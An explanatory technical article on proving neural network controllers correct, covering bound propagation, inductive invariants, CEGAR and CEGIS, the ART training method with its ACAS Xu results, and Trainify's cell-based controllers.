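# Training and synthesizing neural network controllers with proofs of correctness

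## What it means to prove a controller correct

A controller, or policy, is a function that maps the observed state of a system to an action. For a pendulum on a motor, the state is an angle and an angular velocity, and the action is a push one way or the other. For an aircraft, the state might be the position and speed of a nearby aircraft, and the action might be a turn. A neural controller is computed by a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic whose coefficients, called weights, are set by training. Training tends to produce a function that does well most of the time, but it gives no reason to believe that the function always does well.

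Proving a controller correct means showing mathematically that it meets a stated requirement in every situation the requirement covers, including untested ones. In practice, a computer program carries out the proof.

A common test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which neural networks recommend turns. One seemingly simple requirement is that the network should advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, whatever direction either aircraft is flying in. Lin, Zhu and colleagues note in *ART* (2020) that even a well-trained ACAS Xu network breaks this rule for some inputs.

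### Why testing leaves the question open

People usually check a network by running it on many inputs and looking at the outputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues note in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that the set of possible inputs is effectively infinite, so these tests can't cover all of it. A speed can be 310, 310.04 or anything between, and correct outputs at those two speeds don't guarantee correct outputs between them.

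A weaker alternative to proof is a statistical claim, which takes many trials to support when failures are rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that confidence in a failure rate below ε takes at least 1/ε trials. In their example, if one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of good driving, a carmaker must drive at least that far to know whether the car is worth selling. They also tested a simulated humanoid whose task was to stay standing. After 300,000 episodes of training, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A 10,000-episode test of that agent would show no falls about nine times in ten.

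They trained a predictor of failure on earlier, less capable versions of the agent and used it to choose hard starting positions. In the median case, this found a fall after 33 episodes, while random testing needed 110,000. But a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists, which is why *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) separates falsification (looking for a violation) from verification (proving that there is none).

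### Claims about outputs and claims about behaviour

The ACAS Xu rule is an input-output property. Such a property requires that, for every input x in a given region X, the network's output f(x) is in a set Y of acceptable outputs. It does not cover what happens over time.

A controller's actions affect the system it steers, and the results become the controller's next inputs. The controller and the system together form a closed loop. Safety over unlimited time means that in this loop, the system never reaches an unsafe state from any permitted starting state.

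A controller can satisfy a sensible input-output property and still fail to keep the system stable. In an invented example, a cart sits x metres from the centre of a track. Ten times a second the controller sets a velocity u, so the next position is x' = x + 0.1u. The controllers u = −2x and u = −25x both move the cart left when it is right of centre and right when it is left of centre. With the first, x' = 0.8x, so a cart that starts at 1 goes to 0.8, then 0.64, and settles at the centre. With the second, x' = −1.5x, so the same cart goes to −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4, and eventually leaves the track.

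A proof about a network's outputs alone may be of little use for a controller. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) criticize much of the earlier work on verifying networks for ignoring the environment in which the network acts. The survey by Liu and colleagues explicitly excludes closed-loop questions.

For either sort of claim, a proof method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. A method is complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that is true. Liu and colleagues use a stricter definition for their solvers, under which a complete solver never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that isn't real. All the methods they survey are sound, but several give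 up completeness for speed.

### Bounding every output at once

A program can check infinitely many inputs by working with a whole region of them at a time. It does this through an abstraction, a simpler description that covers every behaviour of the original and possibly some that the original does not have. The simplest abstraction for networks is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range and computes with the two ends. Subtracting one range from another gives a range that runs from the lowest first value minus the highest second value to the highest first value minus the lowest second value.

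For any x in [0, 1], x − x is 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) also includes this example. The dependency problem, as this is called, arises because interval arithmetic computes the bounds as if the two occurrences of x could vary separately.

Suppose the result must never exceed 0.6. The range [−1, 1] does not prove this because it includes values such as 0.8. But a result of 0.8 would require the two occurrences of x to have different values, such as 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. This is a spurious counterexample, a violation that appears in the abstraction but cannot occur in the original.

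Refinement solves this by making the abstraction more precise, here by splitting the input range. The intervals give [−0.5, 0.5] on both [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1]. Every x lies in one of these halves, so the result never exceeds 0.5 and the requirement holds. With n equal pieces the intervals give [−1/n, 1/n], so a large enough n proves any upper bound above zero. No number of pieces is enough to prove an upper bound of exactly zero, although that bound also holds. Splitting with intervals is therefore sound, but complete only for properties that hold with some margin.

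The same thing happens in networks. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, give an example of a five-neuron network that computes a steering angle from an intruder's distance d and angle of approach a. Here d lies in [4, 6], a lies in [1, 5], and the output should be at most 20. One hidden neuron computes 2d + 3a, with range [11, 27], and another computes d + a, with range [5, 11]. The output is the first minus the second, so interval arithmetic bounds it by [0, 22]. But an output of 22 would require d = 6 and a = 5 in the first neuron and d = 4 and a = 1 in the second. Splitting the range of a at 3 gives output bounds of [2, 16] and [6, 20], which prove that the output is at most 20.

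A branch-and-bound verifier keeps a list of input regions, which starts with only the whole input range. It takes a region off the list and computes a certified bound, a limit that the output provably does not exceed anywhere in that region. If the bound satisfies the requirement, the region is finished. If it doesn't, the verifier can run the network itself at a point inside the region, and a violation there disproves the requirement. If it finds no violation, it splits the region in two and adds both halves to the list. When the list is empty, the verifier has proved that the requirement holds over the whole input range.

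The choice of which input to split matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues built ReluVal, a tool that uses gradients to pick the input with the most influence on the output. They also proved that repeated bisection shrinks the overestimate below any chosen tolerance in finitely many steps if the network is Lipschitz continuous, as all of their networks are. Lipschitz continuity means that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

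Linear bounds address the cause of the overestimate, which splitting leaves in place. For each neuron, the verifier keeps two linear formulas in the original inputs, a lower and an upper bound on the neuron's value, and puts in numbers only at the end. For x − x, the formulas cancel and the answer is 0. In the steering example, (2d + 3a) − (d + a) is d + 2a, whose range is [6, 16], the exact answer without any splitting. In larger networks, the bounds lose this exactness because of the ReLU, the activation function that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. If a ReLU's input can fall on either side of zero, no single line matches its output. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) encloses the output in a triangle. For an input z' between l (negative) and u (positive), the output is at least 0, at least z', and at most u(z' − l)/(u − l). The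 triangle contains points that the ReLU can't produce, so some overestimate remains. ReluVal fell back to plain numbers at such neurons, but its formulas still cut the overestimate by about 86% compared with plain intervals. DeepPoly and CROWN, which *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) names as typical of the approach, propagate linear upper and lower bounds for every neuron.

### Safety without a time limit

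None of this deals with time yet. One could compute the range of positions the cart can reach after one step, then after two, and so on. An overestimate is enough, because if the overestimated set contains no dangerous states, neither does the real one. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) uses this argument to establish soundness. But a step-by-step calculation by itself covers only the steps computed.

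The standard way to prove safety over unlimited time is to find an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves once inside. Suppose the cart with u = −2x starts within half a metre of the centre and falls off the track beyond two metres. The set of positions with |x| at most 1 is an inductive invariant. It contains every starting position and no unsafe one, and since x' = 0.8x, the cart moves from any position in the set to one within 0.8 of the centre, which is also in the set. The same argument applies to every later step. With u = −25x, this set is not an invariant, because the cart moves from 1 to −1.5, which is outside it.

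The third condition is the hardest to meet. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a pendulum's angle from upright and its angular velocity both start between −20° and 20°, and the pendulum is unsafe if either reaches 90° in either direction. The invariant they found is considerably smaller than the safe region. Presumably some of the safe states it excludes lead to a fall later, so a set that included them would not be inductive.

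An invariant is often easiest to describe with a certificate, a function of the state whose values prove a property. A barrier function proves safety. In the version that Zhu and colleagues use, it must be positive on every unsafe state, zero or negative on every starting state, and must never increase from one step to the next. For the cart, E(x) = x² − 1 is a barrier function because it is positive beyond two metres, negative within half a metre, and changes by 0.64x² − x² = −0.36x² at each step. A Lyapunov function proves convergence. It has its minimum at the target state and decreases as the system moves from any other state, as x² does for the cart. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, compares it to stored energy that runs down.

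An invariant reduces a question about all time to a question about a single step, which the bounding methods can handle. Suppose the formula u = −2x were a network that the verifier could bound only with intervals. For x in [−1, 1], the action lies in [−2, 2], and intervals put the next position in [−1.2, 1.2], so the proof fails. The case that breaks it, x = 1 with u = 2, is spurious, because the controller outputs −2 at x = 1. The verifier can rule it out by splitting the region at zero. For x in [0, 1], the action lies in [−2, 0] and the next position in [−0.2, 1]. For x in [−1, 0], the next position lies in [−1, 0.2]. Both intervals lie within [−1, 1], so a cart that starts in this region is safe at every later step.

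The proof still needs an invariant, which one can guess for the cart. For a real neural controller with complicated dynamics, Zhu and colleagues found the network verifiers of the time ineffective over an infinite horizon, so they looked for a simpler controller to verify instead.

### Two loops that learn from counterexamples

The methods in this field descend mostly from two procedures that computer scientists devised for hardware and software, with confusingly similar names.

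The older is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues introduced in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* in 2000. When a design has too many states to examine one by one, CEGAR merges similar states and checks the smaller model. The paper's example is a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. If green and yellow are merged into one state, "go", the proof that the light always returns to red fails, because the merged model can stay in "go" forever. The real light cannot, so the procedure splits "go" back into green and yellow and repeats the check.

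In general, the loop builds an abstraction, checks it, and stops if the property holds, since the property then holds for the original too. If the check finds a counterexample, the procedure tests whether the original can reproduce it. If so, the procedure reports it to the user. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the procedure uses it to identify which merged state to split. Clarke and colleagues tried this on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, which two other versions of the checking software could not handle, and found a subtle error after three refinements.

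Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) starts without a finished design. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues let a programmer write a program with holes in it, together with a slow but clear specification of what it should do. The computer must fill the holes so that the program agrees with the specification on every input. One solver finds values for the holes that work for a single random input. A second solver then looks for any input on which the completed program disagrees with the specification. If it finds one, the first solver must find values that work for that input and all the earlier ones.

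The list stays surprisingly short. One of the test programs counts the 1s in a 16-bit word, and the loop finished after 21 rounds even though there are 65,536 such words.

Abate describes the two halves as a learner that guesses and a verifier that checks, and the same pattern applies directly to control. Suppose the learner proposes u = −kx for the cart, with k = 25. The verifier returns x = 1, a state from which the cart leaves the invariant. Keeping the cart inside from that state requires k to be between 0 and 20. The learner then tries k = 2, and the verifier finds no violation. For realistic systems, the verifier is often an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions has a solution. Here, it decides whether any state violates the requirement. The learner may adjust a controller, a certificate, or both.

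CEGAR and CEGIS both use counterexamples, but CEGAR uses them to refine an abstraction of a fixed system, while CEGIS uses them to revise a candidate against a fixed requirement. Branch-and-bound on a network belongs with CEGAR, and Wang and colleagues call their splitting similar in spirit to abstraction refinement. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) refines an abstraction of the network instead of splitting the input region. It verifies a smaller abstract network in place of the original and enlarges it when a spurious counterexample appears.

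Both loops lose their original guarantee of finishing when the states are real numbers. The loop of Clarke and colleagues had to finish because it would eventually run out of states to split, and that of Solar-Lezama and colleagues because it would run out of inputs. But a range of positions on a track can be split indefinitely, and there is always another position to return as a counterexample.

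### After training, during training, or at run time

The most obvious time to prove a controller correct is after training, when the network is fixed. ReluVal, which works this way, proved one ACAS Xu property within four hours, while Reluplex, an earlier verifier, had run for more than five days without an answer. If the property is false, however, Lin and colleagues object that the verifier offers little help in repairing the network. The network can be retrained, but it may still violate the property.

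Verification can also be part of training. The training loss then includes the verifier's bound on how badly the network might break the rule, so if training succeeds, the network can be proved to follow the rule. ART does this and also splits the input region as training proceeds. The network may fit the data less well as a result, because training also favors weights that make the bounds tight.

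The remaining option is to leave the network unproved and guard it at run time with a shield, which replaces the network's action with a proven one when the network's action would leave the proven set. Zhu and colleagues build their shield from a short program that imitates the network. They note that a safety proof for the program does not carry over to the network, so they prove that the network and shield are safe together. The proof is still done before deployment, and only the enforcement happens at run time.

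## ART: training a network on regions that are split as it learns

ART (abstraction refinement-guided training), by Lin and colleagues, alternates between updating a network's weights and splitting its input region until a certified bound shows that an input-output property of the network holds throughout the region. The network learns from labelled examples, such as entries in a table of recommended turns, and does not control anything during training.

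Two systems from 2018 had already trained image classifiers against a verifier's bound. DiffAI, by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, computes the bound in differentiable steps, so the training algorithm can compute how each weight affects it. Gowal and colleagues did the same with plain intervals, a method known as interval bound propagation. According to Lin and colleagues, even this simple abstraction produced verifiably robust classifiers that beat the best existing ones.

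Both systems are designed for local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. The region to check is a small box around one image, where bounds tend to be fairly tight. But a rule for aircraft may cover every direction of flight and a wide range of speeds. Over a region that large, the overestimate can be bigger than any real violation, and much of the training goes toward removing violations that the network doesn't have. ART splits the region as it trains to reduce this problem.

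### Measuring how wrong a network is

Lin and colleagues explain the method with a car whose radar tracks a single object. The radar reports the object's relative speed v, which is positive when the car is getting closer to it, and its angle θ in radians. A small network computes one score for reporting the object, y₁, and one for ignoring it, y₂, and the system does whichever scores higher. The network has two hidden neurons:

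q₁ = ReLU(v + 0.5θ) and q₂ = ReLU(v − θ)

y₁ = q₁ − q₂ and y₂ = 0.5q₁ + q₂

The property requires the car to report any object in front of it that is static or getting closer. ART writes such a property as a pair of conditions, Φin on the inputs and Φout on the outputs. Here Φin is v ∈ [0, 5] and θ ∈ [0.5, 2.5], and Φout is y₁ ≥ y₂. The network violates the property at v = 4 and θ = 1, where the scores are 1.5 for reporting and 5.25 for ignoring.

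To train this away, ART needs a number that measures how serious the violation is. It uses the distance from the output to the nearest acceptable output:

dist(y, Φout) = the minimum of ‖y − q‖ over all q that satisfy Φout

The acceptable output nearest to (1.5, 5.25) is (3.375, 3.375), at a distance of 3.75/√2, or about 2.65. An output that already satisfies Φout has distance zero.

This covers one input at a time. For the whole region, ART first computes an abstract output, here using intervals. The intervals are [0.25, 6.25] for q₁ and [0, 4.5] for q₂, which give [−4.25, 6.25] for y₁ and [0.125, 7.625] for y₂. The last two are the sides of a rectangle, which is the abstract output. The loss for the region is the largest distance from any point of the rectangle to Φout. The farthest point is the corner where y₁ is lowest and y₂ is highest, so the loss is (7.625 + 4.25)/√2, or about 8.4.

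Almost half of this loss is spurious, because reaching that corner would require q₁ to be 0.25 in the formula for y₁ and 6.25 in the formula for y₂. The real gap between the scores, y₂ − y₁, is 2q₂ − 0.5q₁. When v is greater than θ, this equals 1.5v − 2.25θ, which reaches its maximum of 6.375 at v = 5 and θ = 0.5. When v is smaller than θ, q₂ is zero and the gap is negative, so the network behaves correctly. The true worst violation is therefore 6.375/√2, or about 4.5.

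Halving both input ranges gives four regions, whose losses range from 3.125/√2 to 9.125/√2. The region with high speeds and small angles has the largest loss and also contains the true worst case. The overestimate in that region is 2.75/√2, half of the 5.5/√2 for the undivided region.

Splitting alone can't bring the loss to zero here, because the network does ignore some approaching objects, and fixing that requires changing the weights. Changing the weights without splitting would also require training away the spurious part of the loss, and those extra changes could make the network's other outputs worse. With both, ART reaches zero loss on this example after 11 iterations, having split the input into 76 regions.

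### The training loop

On each pass, ART adds up the losses of all the current regions to get the correctness loss ℓ_D. It also computes an accuracy loss ℓ_A, which measures the network's error on the labelled examples. If ℓ_D is exactly zero and ℓ_A is below a limit the user sets, ART stops and returns the network.

Otherwise, it takes one step of gradient descent on ℓ_D + ℓ_A, which moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the sum. It then bisects the k regions with the largest losses and starts the next pass with the longer list.

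Training includes an accuracy loss because a property alone is often easy to satisfy in a useless way. The car in the example could satisfy its property by reporting everything.

ART scores each input by estimating how much its range contributes to the loss, then bisects the region along the input with the highest score. The score is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input's range, multiplied by the width of the range. Lin and colleagues describe it as a coarse approximation, similar to the one in ReluVal.

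One can check the choice by hand for the radar example. If v runs from v_lo to v_hi and θ from θ_lo to θ_hi, the loss over the starting region is

(2.5·v_hi − v_lo + 0.25·θ_hi − 2.5·θ_lo)/√2

Moving both ends of the speed range inward by one unit lowers the numerator of this fraction by 3.5, while doing the same to the angle range lowers it by 2.75. The speed range is also wider (5 units versus 2), so speed gets the higher score. Speed is the better range to cut because halving it reduces the largest loss from 11.875/√2 to 9.375/√2, while halving the angle range only reduces it to 11.625/√2.

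The loop is branch-and-bound with an added training step, a combination that later work also uses for stability proofs. An ordinary verifier can discard a region once it has verified it, but ART has to keep the region on its list because the next weight update might invalidate the proof.

Because the regions' losses are added up, splitting a region can increase the total loss even when the bounds improve. In the example, the losses of the four regions sum to 24.5/√2, about twice the loss of the undivided region, although the network hasn't changed. Splitting can therefore give the property more influence over the network's weights relative to accuracy. Lin and colleagues note that users can give each region's loss its own positive weight in the sum without affecting the proof.

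### Why zero loss is a proof

The soundness theorem is that if ART returns a network, the network satisfies the property for every input that the property covers.

If the regions' losses sum to zero, each loss must be zero, because none can be negative. A region's loss is the largest distance from its abstract output to Φout, so a loss of zero means that every point of the abstract output is acceptable. Because the abstraction is sound, those points include every output that the network can produce from the region. ART only ever replaces a region with its two halves, so the regions always cover the whole of Φin, and the network's output is therefore acceptable for every input in Φin.

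The proof's correctness doesn't depend on how training found the weights. A bad choice of k, the learning rate or the input to bisect can make ART slow or make it fail, but it can't produce a false proof, which is why ART can use such a rough score.

However, the theorem applies only if ART returns a network, which is not guaranteed. Gradient descent can settle at a point where the loss is above zero and no small change to the weights reduces it. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) make this objection to ART in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, and one of ART's own experiments supports it.

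The step from "distance zero" to "acceptable" also has a small gap. It works for y₁ ≥ y₂, because the set of acceptable outputs includes its own boundary. If the property were y₁ > y₂, the output (3, 3) would violate it, but its loss would be zero because acceptable outputs lie arbitrarily close to it. Some of the aircraft properties are strict in this way. In one of them, as Leino and colleagues write it, the score for "clear of conflict" must be strictly lower than at least one other score. A network with all its weights set to zero would give every advisory the same score and so violate the property with zero loss.

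The accuracy loss would rule out a network that bad, but not a tie at a few isolated inputs. A tie could occur only where the network's real output touches the edge of the abstract output, which should be rare because the bounds usually overshoot. Leino and colleagues assume that ties don't happen and suggest arbitrarily breaking any that do. Another fix would be to train for y₁ ≥ y₂ + 0.001, which excludes ties.

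### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu was originally a table of recommended turns. At about 2 GB, the table is too large for many unmanned aircraft, so its developers trained neural networks to reproduce it. According to *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022), this reduced the size to about 2 MB.

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds. Each has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 weights. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, which *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) lists as clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second,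 and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the verifier of the same name, used these networks as its case study and checked ten safety properties that have become the standard test. Each network has to satisfy only some of them.

The properties are easy to misread, because the networks recommend the advisory with the lowest score, as *SpecRepair* (2021) points out. Two of the ten deal with an intruder that is far away and much slower. Property 1 requires the score for clear of conflict to stay below 1500. Property 2 requires that this score is never the highest of the five, which means clear of conflict is never the least recommended advisory. Both are weaker than Lin and colleagues' plain-English rule that the network should advise clear of conflict in this situation. For example, a network that recommends a strong left turn and ranks clear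 of conflict second satisfies property 2.

Which advisory comes last matters because the aircraft's sensors are imperfect, so the system doesn't know exactly which state it is in. Leino and colleagues explain that the system averages each advisory's score over the states it might be in, weighted by their probability, and picks the advisory with the best average. Coming last in one state can lower an advisory's average enough that it isn't picked when it should have been.

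Another property covers an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching. Its input region is a box in which the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 in the dataset's units, the direction is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, the relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, and both speeds are high. The network must not recommend "clear of conflict" anywhere in this box. The property does not specify which turn to recommend instead, so the network has to learn that from its training data. The properties also concern only single outputs, so proving all ten would not show that two aircraft stay apart in flight.

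Of the 45 networks, 36 violate at least one of their properties. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) reports that 34 networks fail property 2, one fails property 7 and one fails property 8. Nearly all the unsafe networks have the same fault, so the 36 are a less varied test than they may seem. ART still has to prove every property that applies to each network, including those the network already satisfied.

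### Results on ACAS Xu

The original training data isn't public, so Lin and colleagues sampled 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points uniformly from the input space and labelled each with the original network's answer. They started from the original weights where available, used DeepPoly for the bounds, and let ART create up to 5,000 regions before changing any weights. ART then split up to 200 regions in each epoch (one pass of the loop), for at most 100 epochs. They also ran the same training with splitting turned off.

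| Networks | Splitting | Proved correct | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe | Yes | 100% | 90.38% | 96.10% | 98.70% |
| 36 unsafe | No | 94.44% | 87.88% | 94.45% | 98.22% |
| 9 safe | Yes | 100% | 93.82% | 96.25% | 99.92% |
| 9 safe | No | 88.89% | 86.32% | 94.29% | 99.92% |

With splitting, ART produced a provably correct network in every case. It took about 69 seconds per network on average, against 58 without splitting.

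Without splitting, training against a bound over the whole region was enough for 34 of the 36 unsafe networks and 8 of the 9 safe ones, using an abstraction as good as DeepPoly. Lin and colleagues equate this training without refinement with DiffAI's approach. With splitting, training also succeeded on the remaining three networks and accuracy rose by about two percentage points, but training took 20% longer.

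Splitting looks more important in the paper's 2019 preprint, where accuracy often fell sharply and swung from one epoch to the next when the regions were fixed. Results improved as ART split the input into more regions before training, from 100 to 1,000 to 5,000. With 5,000 regions, many networks did better than those trained without the property.

The nine safe networks satisfied their properties from the start, yet after ART they disagreed with their original answers on almost 4% of the test points. Retraining on a fairly small sample may explain some of this disagreement. Training to tighten the bounds probably also contributed, since a correct network with loose bounds still has a positive loss.

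### What the accuracy figures measure

An accuracy of 96.10% means that ART's network and the original network recommended the same advisory at 96.10% of the test points. The figure does not measure agreement with the table that the original network approximates, or how well an aircraft would fly. The test points are distributed uniformly over the input space, so rare situations count as much as common ones. The 10,000 training points are sparse in five dimensions, because a regular grid of that size would have only about six values per input.

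Lin and colleagues were aware of part of this problem. An unsafe network can give unsafe answers, so its labels might reward the behaviour that ART is supposed to remove. They included the nine safe networks for that reason. This turned out not to matter much, since Leino and colleagues used the same test sets and found no point at which correcting a violation would change the recommended advisory. Violations are so rare that 5,000 random points miss them, so the accuracy test also can't tell a safe network from an unsafe one.

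They used this result to argue for adding a layer to the end of the network instead of retraining it. The layer checks each output against the properties while the network is running. If the order of the scores violates a property, the layer rearranges them, keeping the top advisory wherever the properties allow. It can enforce all ten properties except property 1, which limits the score itself. All 45 corrected networks were safe and had 100% accuracy. The layer adds about 0.26 milliseconds to each prediction, so predictions take up to eight times as long.

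They report that ART lowers accuracy by nearly six percentage points, but the drop is closer to four when ART splits regions. The figures they give for ART, 94.4% and 94.3%, match the rows without splitting in ART's results.

Methods that repair an existing network also tend to score higher than ART. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (2023) reports higher accuracy than ART on the ACAS Xu networks, with a slightly longer running time. But this measure favours repair methods, because when the original network's answers count as correct, the method that changes them least scores best. The comparison shows that ART changes more than the properties require, but not that the changed answers are worse, because the experiments didn't compare them with the table.

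A layer that corrects the network's output has to run every time the network does, and Lin and colleagues criticize such methods in general for this overhead. A network trained with ART needs nothing added after training. But a delay of a quarter of a millisecond is unlikely to matter in an aircraft that queries the network at intervals, so on this benchmark run-time correction looks like the better choice for anyone who already has a network and wants to keep its outputs.

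### A case where training did not reach zero

In the second dataset, a network receives six numbers describing the distances, speeds and directions of two cars on curved paths, and predicts whether they will collide. Each of the 500 properties is a local robustness requirement, meaning that the prediction must not change within a small box around a given data point. The network that came with the dataset satisfied 328 of the properties and was 99.87% accurate.

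ART trained a network with three hidden layers for 100 epochs and proved 481 of the 500 properties, with an accuracy of 96.83%. Training then got stuck at a local minimum where the loss was above zero, so the stopping rule was never met. The 481 proofs are still valid, because the loss is a sum with a separate term for each property, and a term of zero means that property is proved. The network may or may not satisfy the other 19, because a positive term means only that the bound failed to prove the property.

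Splitting mattered much more here than on ACAS Xu. Without it, ART proved only 420 properties and accuracy dropped to 86.3%. This is somewhat surprising, since the regions are small boxes of the kind that DiffAI was designed for. One possible reason is that a single network had to satisfy 500 requirements at once, so the overestimates from many boxes all affected the same weights. The run took 583 seconds with splitting and 419 without.

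The run-time layer of Leino and colleagues enforced all 500 properties with 99.9% accuracy. It can't get stuck as ART did, because it doesn't train anything.

### Training on counterexamples instead

A simpler idea is to train the network, use a verifier to find inputs that violate the property, add those inputs to the training data and repeat. Lin and colleagues tried two versions of this on eight ACAS Xu networks that together cover all ten properties. One version added 5,000 points sampled from the regions where the properties apply, and the other added the counterexamples that ReluVal found. Both failed to enforce the properties in most cases, and accuracy sometimes suffered badly. They stopped the counterexample version after 20 epochs because it was no longer improving. They took these results as evidence that safe networks are harder to obtain by training on counterexamples than by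 training on regions.

The 2019 preprint describes an earlier attempt in more detail and suggests why the method did so badly. The network had four properties to satisfy, and ReluVal returned at most one counterexample for each per epoch, so there were at most four new points alongside 10,000 ordinary ones. A counterexample also doesn't come with a correct answer, since the property only rules out the wrong one, so the researchers trained the network to give any other advisory. After one epoch, the network gave the same advisory for every input, and it kept doing so until the experiment ended.

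Other researchers have since repaired ACAS Xu networks with counterexamples, among them the developers of *SpecRepair*. So the failure seems to come from how the experiment used the counterexamples. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, describe the version that works. In each round, the repair algorithm looks for weights θ that solve this problem:

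minimize J(θ), subject to f(net_θ(xᵢ)) ≥ 0 for every counterexample x₁, …, x_N found so far

J measures how much worse the network does at its task, and f is nonnegative exactly when an output satisfies the property. Each counterexample is now a constraint, so 10,000 ordinary points can't outweigh it. The rest of the loop is CEGIS, with a network's weights in place of the holes in a program.

Boetius and colleagues also tested whether searching for the worst violation in each round is worthwhile. Their theory supports doing so, because with arbitrary counterexamples the loop can run forever on some problems. On the ACAS Xu networks, however, repair was always faster with a verifier that stopped at the first violation it found. Using the worst violations often reduced the number of rounds, but finding them usually took more time than this saved.

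A region still gives the training algorithm more information than a point does. A counterexample constrains the network at only one input, and the network may violate the property at nearby inputs, while the loss for a region covers every input in it. The disadvantage is that ART also has to train away the overestimate in a region's loss, which a counterexample doesn't have because it is a real violation.

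Like ART, repair may never finish. Boetius and colleagues proved that the repair loop terminates for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons, and that it can fail to terminate for ReLU networks if the property covers an unbounded set of inputs. It is not known whether the loop always terminates for ReLU networks when the property covers a bounded set, as the ACAS Xu properties do.

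## Trainify and ReachECO: controllers that choose one action per cell of the state space

ART proves that a network's outputs are acceptable, but not that a vehicle acting on them stays safe. A closed-loop proof has to follow the whole system from step to step, and each step normally needs a new bound on the network, so the overestimates build up. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Tora, a benchmark in which a controller must bring a cart on a spring to rest. When the verifier Verisig 2.0 failed, its bound on the controller's action had reached 10⁷, although the simulated states had spread out only about linearly.

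One way around this is to train a controller that takes the same action everywhere in each small box, or cell, of the state space. If finitely many cells cover the space, the verifier can run the network once per cell to get the exact action for every state in it, instead of bounding the network's output.

Suppose the controller for the cart that moves from x to x + 0.1u has only two cells, [−1, 0) and [0, 1], and outputs u = 2 in the left cell and u = −2 in the right one. The cart moves from the right cell into [−0.2, 0.8] and from the left cell into [−0.8, 0.2). Both ranges lie within [−1, 1], so two short calculations prove that the cart never leaves that interval. However, the cart no longer settles. From 0.05, for example, it moves to −0.15 and back, forever.

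A cell-based controller receives only the cell containing the current state, so splitting a cell lets it choose different actions for states that previously had to share one. Adding a third cell from −0.1 to 0.1, with action zero, lets the cart stop within 0.1 of the centre from any starting point, which no choice of weights could achieve with two cells. In ReluVal, splitting a region only tightens the bound on a fixed network. In ART, splitting affects the weights through the loss, but the trained network still receives exact inputs and can respond differently to any two of them.

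### How Trainify trains and verifies

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) builds a training loop on this idea. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions in a simulator and training adjusts its weights to increase a score called the reward. The paper's running example is the mountain car, which must get from a valley to the top of the hill on its right. The car's state consists of a position p between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity v between −0.07 and 0.07.

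Trainify starts by cutting the range of each variable into equal intervals. A cell consists of one interval for each variable, and the network receives the two ends of each interval, so it has four inputs here instead of two. A car at p = 0.13 and v = 0.004 might be in the cell [0, 0.2] × [0, 0.02], and the network would receive 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.02. The simulator still moves the car from its exact state. Otherwise, standard training algorithms work as usual.

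The user writes the requirements in ACTL, a logic for statements about every possible future of a system. In ACTL, A means "on every path", G "always", F "eventually", X "at the next step" and U "until". The mountain car has two requirements:

AF(p > 0.45): the car eventually reaches the hilltop.

AG(|p − 0.2| < 0.05 → v > 0.02): whenever the car is within 0.05 of position 0.2, its velocity is above 0.02.

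The first is a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen. An inductive invariant alone can't prove it, because a car that stays in the valley forever never leaves the safe set. ACTL can't state that something happens in some possible future. Trainify deliberately accepts this restriction because it checks an abstraction of the system, and a future that exists in the abstraction might not exist in the real system.

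The abstraction is a graph with an arrow from each cell to every cell that the car might reach from it in one step. Suppose the network picks the action 0.001 in the cell [0, 0.2] × [0, 0.02]. The next position is p + v, which lies in [0, 0.22]. The next velocity is v + 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(3p), which lies in [−0.0015, 0.0189]. (Jin and colleagues print [−0.0035, 0.0165], which doesn't follow from their formula and leaves out the highest velocities.) If the neighbouring cells are the same size, the box formed by these two ranges overlaps four cells, including the starting cell, and each gets an arrow. Once the graph is complete, a model checker, a program that decides such properties on finite graphs, checks every requirement.

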